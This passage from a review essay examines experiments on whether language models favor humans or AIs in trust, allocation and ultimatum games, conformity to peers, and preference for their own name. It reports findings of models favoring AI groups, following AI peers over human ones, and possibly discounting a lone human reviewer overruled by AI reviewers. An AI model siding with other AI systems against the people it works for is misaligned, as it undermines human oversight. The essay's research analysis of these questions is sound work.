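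Neither experiment measures favoritism in the strict sense, since the algorithm gains nothing from a high rating or a winning bet.

### Sending money to humans and AIs

Money games come closer to measuring favoritism because the partner receives something. An early example is *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 and a range of older models played the trust game, starting with $10. Most of the models sent more to a partner described in the prompt as human than to one described as an LLM agent.

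The study also included a baseline in which the prompt didn't say whether the partner was a human or an AI. Compared with this baseline, Vicuna-33b, a small open model, sent $0.40 more to a human and $0.84 less to an LLM agent, so about two-thirds of the $1.24 gap came from giving the AI less. For comparison, directly instructing another model, text-davinci-003, not to trust the other player lowered its transfers by $1.26.

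Xie and colleagues had the models play as people, using one of 53 invented personas in each trial, each with a name, age, gender, job and background. A model playing a human analyst may send more to a human because of the persona, because of a human-favoring norm, or because it predicts that a real analyst would do so. The study therefore covers only the human identity in the crossed design, and its results cannot show what the same models would do without a persona.

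It is also unclear how much of a transfer reflects trust. In the dictator game, the partner cannot return anything, so a player who sends money only in hope of a return should send nothing. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.30 in this game and $6.90 in the trust game, while human participants in an earlier study sent $3.60 and $6.00. Most of what GPT-4 sent did not depend on getting anything back, so its transfers look more like generosity than trust.

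*Social Priors* used the same two games to test whether training can change such behavior. The researchers took copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained each on a set of about 12,000 invented documents, such as news articles, forum threads and policy briefs. The sets described the same tasks but gave different reasons why people use AI assistants. In the prosocial set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in the antisocial set they mostly wanted to exploit them. Two other sets described users who pursued legitimate personal goals or just wanted to finish a task.

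The trust game compared the prosocial, antisocial and original models. The partner was a person, an "AI-assistant user" (a person who regularly uses an AI assistant) or an AI agent. With no record of the partner's past behavior, the prosocial model expected a larger return than the antisocial model from all three partners, and the difference was largest for AI-assistant users. It also sent more than the antisocial model to people and AI-assistant users, while the difference for AI agents was smaller. People's advantage over AI agents was therefore larger after prosocial training than after antisocial training, although neither set of training documents was about how to treat AI agents.

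The antisocial model also treated human partners differently depending on how they were described. After reading a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned generous amounts, it sent $7.30 to a person but $3.70 to an AI-assistant user with the same record. The prosocial model sent about $8.60 to both.

The antisocially trained model sent much less money when a person, rather than a random device, controlled the return. When the record showed ten exchanges with very small returns, the model sent $0.08 if a person decided how much to return and $7.19 if a device with the same record did. Another participant would keep the rest in both cases, so the training did not simply make the model unwilling to let someone else have the money. By contrast, when Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4's personas, 72% accepted a risky option whose outcome depended on another player, and only 21%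 accepted a gamble with the same odds.

A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, reproduced part of this pattern. It sent an unfamiliar person $1.10 after antisocial training, $3.40 after prosocial training and $2.30 without either. When the recipient had an exploitative record, the antisocial version sent more to a device than to a person ($3.50 against $1.50), as in Qwen. But OLMo's prosocial version sent the device even more ($6.50), whereas in Qwen the antisocial version sent the device more than the prosocial version did. The original Qwen model also sent less to strangers than either trained version did, so the training affected how much the models sent overall as well as which recipients got more.

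The effect does not seem to come from negative text about AI. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen on writing about misaligned AI systems, and it did not develop the same beliefs about users or the same pattern of transfers. Beliefs about users also shifted when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text. The model endorsed the antisocial account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. A human-favoring norm may therefore vary between models, depending on how their training text describes people.

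### When the other player is the model itself

Long and Teplica tested whether models treat a supposed copy of themselves differently from another AI. In their public goods game, two players each receive 10 points in each of 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60% and is split evenly. Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping points, but both players do best if both contribute. The prompt told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that its opponent had its own name, which was false in the two-player games. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 mostly contributed less against their supposed selves when told to prioritize collective welfare, and mostly contributed more when told to maximize their own payoff. When both players had selfish instructions, GPT-4o contributed 3 more points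 per round against its namesake. This difference fell to a statistically insignificant 0.1 after the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round. In a third study, with four real copies of each model, Sonnet 4 under the collective instruction contributed more when it was told that it faced copies of itself, the reverse of the first result. A model also has a strategic reason to respond to its own name, since a copy will probably reason as it does. The game had no human opponent, so it tests only whether models distinguish themselves from other AIs.

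### No single default direction

These studies used different models in different years, so their results could disagree because of the models rather than the measures. Two comparisons avoid this problem by applying different measures to the same model. In the 2024 experiments by Bo and colleagues, six of the eight models favored the human in stated trust but the algorithm in bets.

*Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners* describes 2,000 simulated conversations between GPT-3.5 and partners labeled "human" or "AI", all of which were the same language model. GPT-3.5 asked the "humans" more questions, was more polite to them and referred more often to mental states. With the "AIs" it used more words and a more positive tone. Whether GPT-3.5 appears to treat humans or AIs better therefore depends on which behavior is measured.

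Whether a model favors humans or AIs by default therefore depends on the measure, and the results of Bo and colleagues show that it can also change between generations of models. A human-favoring norm is harder to identify as a result, because a model may have one for politeness but not for money. An experiment on assigned identity also has to include its own no-identity baseline, with the same model version and the same choice as the conditions with an identity. None of these studies supplies that baseline for the simplest choice, dividing points between a human and an AI when the model has nothing to gain from either.

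## Dividing points between AI and human recipients

Johnson and Obradovich (2023) gave AI agents an early version of this choice in the dictator game. Their most generous agent shared about as much as people share with one another, but it gave substantially less to the human experimenter or an anonymous charity than to other AI agents. This gap could reflect favoritism toward AIs, but the recipients also differed in other ways. An experimenter may seem less deserving than a stranger, and a charity is not a person. The agent also gave from its own endowment, so its choices reflected self-interest as well as its view of the recipient.

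In *Will LLM-powered Agents Bias Against Humans?* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents divided points between two anonymous others, which avoided these problems. The paper is another version of *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*.

### The allocation task

The 64 agents ran by default on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent's profile gave it a number, a group and the character of a middle-school boarder, with a name, age, gender, interests and personality traits. In the all-agent condition, the researchers divided the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the human condition, all 64 faced a group described as human, although no humans took part.

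In each trial, an agent divided points between two recipients by choosing a column from a 13-column matrix like Tajfel's. It knew only each recipient's group and received nothing itself. The recipients could both be from its own group, both from the other group, or one from each. In mixed pairs, the agent's own group always had the top row.

The researchers used three families of matrices, which differ in how much the other group loses when the agent favors its own. These are five of the 13 columns in each, with the top row's points first:

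| Column | Double-penalty | Equal-penalty | Half-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / −21 | 18 / 6 | 19 / −14 |
| 4 | 6 / −9 | 15 / 9 | 7 / −8 |
| 7 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 12 | −2 / −2 |
| 10 | −9 / 6 | 9 / 15 | −8 / 7 |
| 13 | −21 / 12 | 7 / 18 | −14 / 19 |

For example, an agent in Group A might use the equal-penalty matrix to divide points between a Group A member and a Group B member. Column 7 gives each recipient 12 points. Each step to the left moves one point from the Group B member to the Group A member, so column 4 gives the Group A member 15 points and the Group B member 9. When one side gains 2 points in the double-penalty family, the other typically loses 4, while in the half-penalty family a gain of 4 points for one side typically means a loss of 2 for the other.

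Pairs of recipients from the same group provide the baselines. An agent cannot favor its own group in these pairs, so its choices reveal any other habit, such as picking the middle column or preferring whoever is in the top row. Wang and colleagues counted a result as bias only if the mean for mixed pairs was significantly lower than both baselines.

### Bias against agents but not against humans

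The mean chosen columns were these:

| Matrix family | Other group | Mixed pair | Both from own group | Both from other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | Agents | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 |
| Double-penalty | Humans | 6.73 | 6.70 | 6.86 |
| Equal-penalty | Agents | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 |
| Equal-penalty | Humans | 6.72 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Half-penalty | Agents | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 |
| Half-penalty | Humans | 6.95 | 7.05 | 6.94 |

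Choices for mixed pairs moved well to the left of the baselines in every family when the other group consisted of agents, but stayed at the baselines when it consisted of humans. In the equal-penalty family, where each column changes the gap between the recipients by 2 points, the agents on average gave members of their own group about 5.7 points more than they gave agents in the other group, but only about 0.6 points more than they gave humans.

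With the half-penalty matrix, for example, an agent in Group A called Student 32 chose column 7 both for two members of its own group and for two members of Group B, and called both choices fair. For a mixed pair, it chose column 1, which gave the Group A member 19 points and the Group B member −14. Its stated reason was "I want to support my own group member the most."

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the bias. According to an appendix, higher-numbered columns favor the top row, which would mean that the agents favored the other group. The printed matrices, the main text and Student 32's choice all show the opposite, so the sentence in the appendix is almost certainly a mistake. When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the equal-penalty matrix, the agents' choices moved to the other end, so the agents were responding to the payoffs and not simply choosing low column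 numbers.

The size of the bias is harder to interpret because a column is worth a different number of points in each family. Measured in columns, the bias was largest in the half-penalty family, at about 3.8, compared with 2.7 in the equal-penalty family and 2.1 in the double-penalty family. The researchers conclude that agents favor their group more when doing so penalizes the other side less. But a choice near the double-penalty mean puts the agent's own group about 11 points ahead, almost twice the lead in the equal-penalty family, even though the shift in columns is smaller.

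The half-penalty matrix gives agents another reason to leave the middle. In this family, the two recipients together get −4 points in column 7 and +5 in column 1, although the appendix describes the total as fixed. In the equal-penalty family, the total is fixed except in column 13, where it is 25 instead of 24. An agent that wanted the largest total in the half-penalty family would choose column 1 or column 13. If both recipients were from the same group, it would have no reason to prefer either end, and an even mix of the two would average 7, the same as always choosing the middle. The baselines could therefore miss a concern for the total that looks like favoritism in mixed pairs. The equal-penalty result does not have this problem.

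None of the three families can distinguish helping one side from harming the other, because column 1 always gives the agent's own group both the most points and the largest lead. In some of Tajfel's matrices, participants had to choose between the two.

### Why the human label might have removed the bias

Wang and colleagues propose that two separate mechanisms produced these results. They suggest that the model learned from human writing to favor its own side, and that it also learned a norm of treating humans well, which it follows only when it believes a real human is present. When the researchers led agents to doubt that the humans were real, the bias against humans returned.

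The other group was still labeled human, so this result counts against the simplest alternative, that the word "human" makes the model split points evenly whatever else the prompt contains. It is weaker evidence that the model has a belief about who receives the points. The reason for doubt is also text in the prompt, and the model may be following whichever description of the other group seems more authoritative.

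Mentioning humans might also make a model more careful about fairness in general, not just toward humans, perhaps because the experiment then looks like a test of whether AIs treat people well. A researcher could check this by having an agent divide points between two agents from different groups while a third group consists of humans. If the bias between the agent groups disappeared too, that would point to a general effect, whereas if it remained, the even split would be specific to human recipients.

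The group bias may instead have persisted while a separate preference for humans canceled it, as in the earlier example where a norm and an identity effect produced an even split. The three matrix families make this less likely. A fixed preference for humans worth 2.7 columns would cancel the bias in the equal-penalty family, but it would leave humans about 0.6 columns ahead in the double-penalty family and about 1.1 columns behind in the half-penalty family. The means for mixed pairs were within 0.2 columns of the baselines in all three. Cancellation would therefore require a preference for humans that grew and shrank with the group bias, so a mechanism that turns the bias off is a simpler explanation.

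Putting a human in the agent's own group and an AI in the other would test this. If the two tendencies add, both should now lower the equal-penalty mean, by 2.7 columns each, to about 1.5. If a human's presence removes group bias, the mean should stay near 7.

The agents gave humans about as much as they gave members of their own group, not more, so "favoring" is too strong a word even if the proposed mechanism is right. The result is consistent with a norm against discriminating against humans, which might have no effect when there is no bias to restrain.

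Soffer and colleagues found a similar exception in a different task, where their models discounted the answers of other out-groups but not those of humans. One explanation they offer is that training rewards deference to human input. The possibility mentioned earlier, that a model assumes unlabelled participants are human, is a more serious problem for the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

### The agents were students, not AIs

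In the all-agent condition, neither the agent's profile nor the task prompt stated that anyone was an AI. They described the agent as a student in one group who would divide points between other students. GPT-4o-mini may well have treated those students as children, in which case the supposed bias against agents was a bias between two groups of children. The experiment would then have compared students not labeled as human or AI with students labeled human, rather than AIs with humans.

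Wang and colleagues report that the agents did not see their demographic details during the task. But the task prompt opened by calling the agent a student, and Student 32 referred to the recipient it favored as "my classmate".

The student identity suggests another reason the bias disappeared. A schoolchild who learns that the members of the other group are human learns that they are like him or her. The label could then have widened the in-group, as in Gaertner and Dovidio's experiments, even if the model had no special norm about humans. It could also have had the opposite effect, because pointing out that the others are human may imply that the agent's own group is not. The published results cannot show which the model inferred, if either.

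The agent's own group also doubled in size, from 32 members in the all-agent condition to 64 in the human condition. In addition, the agents wrote reflections after each trial and kept them in memory. Over the all-agent run, their choices for mixed pairs drifted further toward their own group, while in the human condition they moved closer to the baselines. The averages therefore combine the effect of the label with the effect of an agent reading its own earlier reasoning. Chen makes a related criticism that this experiment and others with repeated rounds do not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the history.

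The paper stars any p-value up to 0.1, twice the usual cutoff of 0.05, but this does not affect the main result, since all the differences that establish bias in the all-agent condition reached p ≤ 0.01. A bigger concern is that an agent that remembers its earlier choices may repeat them, so its choices carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Chen deals with this by treating each society of interacting agents as a single observation.

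The agent's own payoff could also matter. It received nothing from its own choice, but according to the task prompt, its final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. An agent that expected its own group to be generous might favor that group in return, even if membership itself made no difference to it. Because the two recipients were anonymous, it could not reward anyone in particular, but it could still follow a rule that would benefit it if the rest of its group did the same.

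The study therefore provides no direct evidence about assigned AI identity. It shows that describing the other group as human can remove a bias that GPT-4o-mini otherwise displays while playing a student. The agents' choices also do not show how real students would behave. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma found that giving models a human-like identity does not by itself make them act like people in dictator games.

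The result may not hold for other models either. In a similar task, where the model also had nothing to gain, Chen found that arbitrary group labels widened the gap between the two recipients by 2.7 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and by 9.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra, but did not widen it for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. A norm against favoritism would therefore have much more favoritism to restrain in some of these models than in others.

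### Offers from models addressed as AIs

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000. In some trials the model made the offer on its own behalf, and in others it advised a person. The study used no personas or groups.

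The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of the total the models offered to a human than to an AI. A negative number means the AI got the larger offer. The figures come from the paper's regressions, which control for the size of the total.

| Model | Acting for itself | Advising a person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −39.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 | +2.8 |
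| Llama 3.2 3B | +32.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.0 | +0.6 |

When acting for themselves, four of the six models, including the smaller Llama, offered more to humans, while Gemma and the larger Llama offered more to AIs. When advising a person, however, the larger Llama offered more to humans.

Advising a person resembles being an AI allied with humans, since the model acts on a human's behalf. But it also means that the model is giving away the user's money instead of its own. The larger Llama offered another AI almost the entire sum when the money was its own, and far less when it belonged to the user. A change in how it treats humans and AIs could therefore result from the model being more careful with someone else's money.

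Larger offers to humans could also be strategic rather than a sign of favoritism. People often reject offers they consider unfair, which leaves the proposer with nothing. When GPT-5 mini divided $10 on its own behalf, it offered an AI about 7% and a human about 18%, and the risk of rejection alone could explain the difference. Many of the models' written explanations focused on getting the offer accepted, although Araujo and Uhlig caution that such explanations do not reliably reveal how a model reached its decision.

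The prompts also differed in more than the counterpart's label. When a model played for itself against an AI, the prompt described the counterpart as "another artificial intelligence model", which implies that the model is an AI too. When it played against a human, the prompt mentioned only "a person" and implied nothing about the model. The difference between the two offers may therefore reflect the recipient's label, the hint about the model's own identity, or both. The hint could matter, since *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that even slight variations in a user's prompt can significantly affect how models decide. Stating the model's identity in the same words against both kinds of opponent would separate the two effects, and using a dictator game would remove the risk of rejection.

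## Following the answers of AI and human peers

Soffer and colleagues used the same identity statement whether the counterparts were AIs or humans, so a hint about the model's own identity cannot explain a difference between the two. Their experiment also has no offers to reject. The seven peers who agree on a wrong answer gain nothing when the model adopts it, so the experiment measures influence rather than generosity.

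### Asch's line test, adapted for models

The procedure comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which Jetten and Hornsey (2014) describe in *The line between conformity and resistance*. A participant had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several of Asch's assistants, posing as participants, had called out the same wrong answer. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but 76% of participants went along with the group at least once.

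Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions of varying difficulty and logic puzzles about the order of objects. In one question, the models had to classify a student's proposal about plant growth as a conclusion, a hypothesis, a theory or a statement.

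The model first answers each question alone. If it answers correctly, it gets the same question again in a fresh session, where the prompt lists seven peers, each with a label and an answer letter, such as "C" for "theory". The peers give no arguments. An identity statement of one or two sentences assigns the model to a group.

The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switches from its correct answer to the one its peers gave. If a model switches to the peers' answer in 17 of 100 trials, picks some other wrong answer in 4 and keeps its own in 79, the rate is 17%.

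### AI peers had more influence than human peers

The table shows the average conformity rates, first when the model replied with only a letter and then when it was prompted to explain its reasoning before answering.

| Peers who gave the wrong answer | Letter only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No labels and no identity statement | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
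| Own color group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Other color group | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Own model family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% |

In letter-only mode, AI peers raised conformity by about 4 points over the unlabeled baseline (p = 0.0075). Human peers lowered it by 1.4 points, but this change was not statistically significant. In a direct comparison, models followed AI peers 5.6 points more often than human peers (p = 0.0001).

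The arbitrary groups produced a much larger gap of 12.2 points, mostly because models discounted peers of the other color. Soffer and colleagues say in-group favoritism was strongest between AIs and humans, but they mean only the increase over the baseline. That increase was 4.2 points for AI peers and 3.1 for peers of the same color, each with a margin of error of almost 3 points, so the ranking is uncertain. If favoritism means the difference between how models treat the two groups, it was weakest between AIs and humans.

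One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, also distorts the averages. It followed unlabeled peers 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and it conformed less when peers had a label of any kind. Without this model, the increase for AI peers is slightly larger, at 4.6 points.

### What "like you" adds

The phrase "AI assistants like you" may encourage the model to side with AI peers, but comparing the prompts suggests that the words "like you" have little effect. The prompt about model families uses them for some peers and the color prompt doesn't, yet peers from the model's own group produced the same 16.4% in both. The words could also weaken the influence of peers they don't describe, but the largest such reduction appeared in the color groups, where the prompt doesn't use them. Because the prompts also differ in other ways, a proper test would delete only those two words.

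The word "AI" may matter more if models associate AIs with skill at exam questions. That could explain the preference for AI peers without any sense of belonging, but it cannot explain the results for the color groups, since color is unrelated to ability. Soffer and colleagues leave open whether the color label makes a model classify itself as a group member or only triggers a learned association between a label and an expected answer.

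### How people respond to the same pressure

Soffer and colleagues compare their results with those of *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990). They report that conformity among people in the earlier study rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when it came from another. On these figures, people followed their own group about seven times as often as another group. The ratio for models was about four between color groups and 1.5 between AIs and humans.

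But 32% does not seem to be a neutral baseline. Knowt's *Abrams et al. (1990)*, a set of study notes, describes 50 psychology students who judged lines alongside three of the researchers' assistants. The assistants posed as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history, and participants answered either aloud or in private. The notes give 32% as the rate across all participants, and all four conditions they list involve groups. This fits with *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996), which describes the study's level of conformity as comparable to Asch's. Without a neutral condition, we cannot tell how much of the 50-point gap comes from favor toward insiders and how much from resistance to outsiders.

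The 58% and 8% also apply only to answers given aloud. They correspond to averages of 5.23 and 0.75 conforming answers in nine trials, according to another set of notes, Knowt's *asch*. Abrams and colleagues found that when participants answered privately, the in-group's influence fell and the out-group's rose, and the notes report no significant difference between the two. Much of the gap in public answers may therefore have come from participants' concern about how they looked to their own group.

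The private condition is probably the better comparison for a language model, because the prompt does not mention that the peers will see its answer. By that comparison, the models' group bias looks less like a weaker version of the human one. But Abrams and colleagues had only about 12 people in each condition, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in private. Another experiment, *Peer influence*, found that people's estimates matched those of in-group members in 67.8% of trials and those of out-group members in 65.4%, a small but significant gap. Researchers could test whether an audience affects models' answers by adding a sentence to the prompt about who will see them.

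### Why models did not discount human peers

Models gave less weight to peers of the other color or the other model family. Training that rewards deference to human input may protect human peers from the same treatment, but any such protection is limited. As Soffer and colleagues point out, a model trained simply to agree with people should follow human peers most, but these models followed AI peers more. Deference to humans would therefore have to offset the reduced weight without giving human peers much additional influence.

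If models instead assume that unlabeled participants are human, the label "human participant" would add no information, so conformity would stay near 13.3%. The study also could not detect a tendency to give human answers less weight, because that tendency would already have lowered the baseline. Researchers could check this by asking models, in a separate session, what kind of participants they think the unlabeled peers are, or by repeating the experiment with base models, which have not been trained to defer to users.

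### The missing human identity

The prompt did not give the models a human identity, so the study cannot show whether a model with that identity would follow human peers more than AI peers.

Changing a model's assigned color reversed which peers it followed more. Changing its assigned identity between "human" and "AI" could do the same, but this is far from certain.

Separating a norm from an identity effect by the method introduced earlier requires the missing condition, in which models are told that they are human. Suppose that sharing a label has the same effect for AIs and humans as for colors, 12.2 points. Since models followed AI peers only 5.6 points more often than human peers, a separate tendency to follow humans would have to account for the 6.6-point difference. A model told that it is human should then follow human peers 18.8 points more often than AI peers, because the two effects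 would add up.

But if a model treats AIs as more reliable regardless of its own assigned identity, it would still follow AI peers 5.6 points more often when given the human identity. The published results fit both predictions equally well.

### One peer who gives the right answer

In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. When nobody had a label, one correct peer barely changed the models' conformity, which was 14.1% instead of 13.3%.

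When peers were labeled by group, models followed a wrong majority more often if one outsider gave the correct answer. They followed six wrong AI peers 20.0% of the time when a seventh peer, a human, was right, compared with 17.4% when all seven peers were AIs and all were wrong. With color groups, the rate rose from 16.4% to 22.5%. Perhaps a single different label draws attention to the boundary between the groups, which self-categorization theory predicts would increase conformity within them.

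Soffer and colleagues warn that an AI agent might discount a human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved a change. The evidence for human objectors is weak, because the increase of 2.5 points barely reaches significance (p = 0.045) and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons.

### Written reasoning weakened the group effects

Asking the models to explain their reasoning halved conformity to unlabeled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also reduced the gap between conformity to AI peers and to human peers from 5.6 percentage points to 0.8, too small to distinguish from chance. Once the models explained their reasoning, a correct human among wrong AI peers slightly lowered conformity, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

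Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralizes most of the group effects, but this depends on comparing each group with the unlabeled baseline. When the groups are compared directly, a model's own color still had 3.2 points more influence than the other color, and its own family had 3.3 points more than GPT models. Both differences are statistically significant. With reasoning, the bias between AIs and humans disappeared, but the color and model-family biases remained in weaker form.

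Reasoning may weaken the group effects because a model that works through the problem itself has less need of a peer's answer, whether that peer is labeled human or AI. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, both with and without reasoning, so the group effects might return on questions that reasoning does not settle. Soffer and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning makes models less willing to accept a majority that is right, so more independence does not always mean better judgment.

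### Safety-aligned and unaligned peers

Soffer and colleagues then replaced the groups with claims about safety. In one version, the prompt described the model as a "safety-aligned AI system", meaning one "trained and evaluated to act in accordance with human safety guidelines", and labeled each peer as safety-aligned or unaligned. Other prompts placed the model in the unaligned group or left its own status out. These were the conformity rates in letter-only mode:

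| The model's own status in the prompt | Safety-aligned peers | Unaligned peers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-aligned | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| Not stated | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Unaligned | 14.9% | 11.6% |

The researchers varied both the model's status and the peers' label, so their effects can be separated. Models followed peers labeled aligned more under every status, but the gap was 21.0 points when the models were told they were aligned and only 3.3 when told they were unaligned. If the effects add, the peers' label accounts for about 12 points and the model's own status for about 9. In a second version, which used an outside safety audit instead of alignment, the model's own status accounted for about 5 points.

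This result is some of the best evidence in the study that an assigned identity changes whom a model follows, since only the model's status changed while the peers and their answers stayed the same. It does not rule out instruction following, because a model told that it is unaligned may just be playing a character who distrusts safety-conscious systems.

The safety-aligned identity is the closest the study comes to an AI allied with humans. Models told that they were aligned almost never followed unaligned AIs, which implies that being a fellow AI does not guarantee influence. A prompt that allies a model with humans might similarly lead it to discount AIs outside the alliance.

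This does not show that such a model would trust humans more, because none of the peers in this part of the study were human. Unlike "allied", the word "aligned" also suggests reliability. Models preferred aligned peers by 14.8 points even when the prompt did not mention the models' own status. Much of the effect therefore comes from the peers' apparent trustworthiness rather than from any alliance.

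### Peers with similar personas

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the group labels with personas. The prompt might tell the model that it is a 35-year-old software engineer who values logical reasoning. The model then sees the answers of two agents, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one, and chooses its own answer. A language model wrote six versions of each persona, from "almost same" to "completely unrelated", so the peers vary in how closely they resemble the model's assigned persona. The study never labels a peer as human or AI.

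When both peers gave different wrong answers, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B usually adopted the more similar peer's answer more often than the other's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's preference for the more similar peer was 4.3 points when the two peers were about equally similar, and 20.8 points when they differed most in similarity. Qwen3-8B's preference grew from 0 to 35.5 points.

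To test whether the personas or the answers caused this, Lei and colleagues replaced the peers' personas with the labels "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2". The model kept its own persona, but its preference for the similar peer fell close to zero. The researchers take this as confirmation that identity drives the bias.

The test rules out a difference in the answers themselves as the cause of the preference. But without the descriptions, nothing identifies the similar peer to the model, so the preference would have disappeared whichever part of the description had caused it. In the paper's example, the engineer's similar peer is a data scientist who emphasizes analytical thinking, while the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Anyone, including another artist, might trust the data scientist more on a technical question.

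Showing the same two peers to a model with the artist's persona would separate the effect of similarity from that of apparent expertise. The model would side with the artist if similarity were the cause, but still side with the data scientist if expertise were. Lei and colleagues do not report this swap, though they used many different starting personas, which may partly balance out expertise.

In another test, each model saw only one peer, who gave the same wrong answer under either a similar or a dissimilar persona. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time from a similar peer and 30.8% from a dissimilar one. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which adopted it 75.5% and 72.6% of the time. The personas had some effect even without a rival peer, but most of the influence came from seeing any answer.

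In Lei and colleagues' study, telling the model to judge answers only by their correctness, whoever gave them, reduced the bias more than two longer procedures that made it examine both sides. Lehr and colleagues' models, by contrast, kept their preferences when asked to be unbiased. Lei and colleagues were more specific, instructing the model to ignore similarity to a peer.

The bias also lowered accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, when the two peers differed most in similarity, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly if only the similar peer was right, but 58.0% if only the dissimilar peer was right. It scored 52.8% when both peers were wrong, so it made almost no use of the dissimilar peer's correct answers. When the two peers were about equally similar, it scored about 72% whichever of them was right.

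The researchers assigned the right and wrong answers without regard to the personas' expertise, so a model that followed the apparent expert's answer would lose accuracy here even if doing so usually made it more accurate. These losses therefore do not prove that the model was following a bad rule.

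## Telling a model that it is a different model

A persona such as "software engineer" implies a profession and a way of thinking, and a model's choices may follow those instead of the identity itself. A chatbot's name implies much less. In 72 experiments on eight models, Lehr and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences follow the name in its prompt even when that name is false.

### Pairing words with names

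Most of the experiments use a word-pairing task. The prompt lists eight good words, such as "love" and "smart", and eight bad ones, such as "war" and "dumb". After each word, the model has to write one of two names, for example GPT or Gemini. A pairing favors GPT if it joins GPT to a good word or Gemini to a bad one. The score for GPT is the share of pairings that favor it, so 1 means the model paired GPT with all the good words and none of the bad ones, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means no preference.

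Suppose GPT-4o writes its own name after six good words and two bad ones, writes "Gemini" after six bad words and one good one, and answers "both" for the remaining good word. The researchers drop that last word. Of the other 15 pairings, 12 favor GPT, so the score is 12/15, or 0.8. They average the scores from many separate sessions, usually 240. The score always measures favoritism toward the model's real name, even when the prompt assigns a false one.

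### A preference that depended on one sentence

In their public chat products, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred their own names, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98. Claude sometimes explicitly declined to attach bad words to a competitor and wrote its own name after every word. Lehr and colleagues excluded these sessions, which made up 16 of the 96 with Gemini as the rival. Including them lowers Claude's score from 0.93 to 0.86.

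When the researchers ran GPT-4o through its API, the interface that programs use, the preference disappeared. GPT scored 0.53 against Gemini and 0.51 against Claude, and neither result differed significantly from 0.5. The chat product has a system prompt that apparently begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", while the API does not add that sentence. Lehr and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name because it had not been told which name was its own.

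The average was 0.51 because GPT-4o favored its own name in 120 sessions and Claude's in 118. Most sessions were heavily one-sided, so it seems to have picked one name as the good one and stuck with it, with about even odds of picking either. A score near 1 therefore means that the model picked the same favorite almost every time. It is a poor measure of how strong the preference was within a session, because sessions were one-sided even when the model had no identity to favor.

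The researchers then added one sentence to the API's system prompt stating the model's name and maker, either the true ones or a rival's. The table includes four open-weight models that they tested in January 2026.

| Model tested | Rival | Score when told its true name | Score when told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
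| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 0.643 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | 0.991 | 0.318 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Mistral | 0.958 | 0.606 |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 0.913 | 0.393 |

Telling GPT-4o its true name restored its preference for itself. When it was told that it was Gemini, it favored Gemini instead in all 240 sessions.

The preference did not reverse in two of the eight comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant preference when told that it was ChatGPT, and DeepSeek v3.2 still preferred its real name when told that it was Mistral. Gemini may not have adopted the ChatGPT identity. In a version of the task with words such as "me" and "they", 44% of its pairings still matched its real identity when it was told that it was ChatGPT, compared with 4% when it was told that it was Claude.

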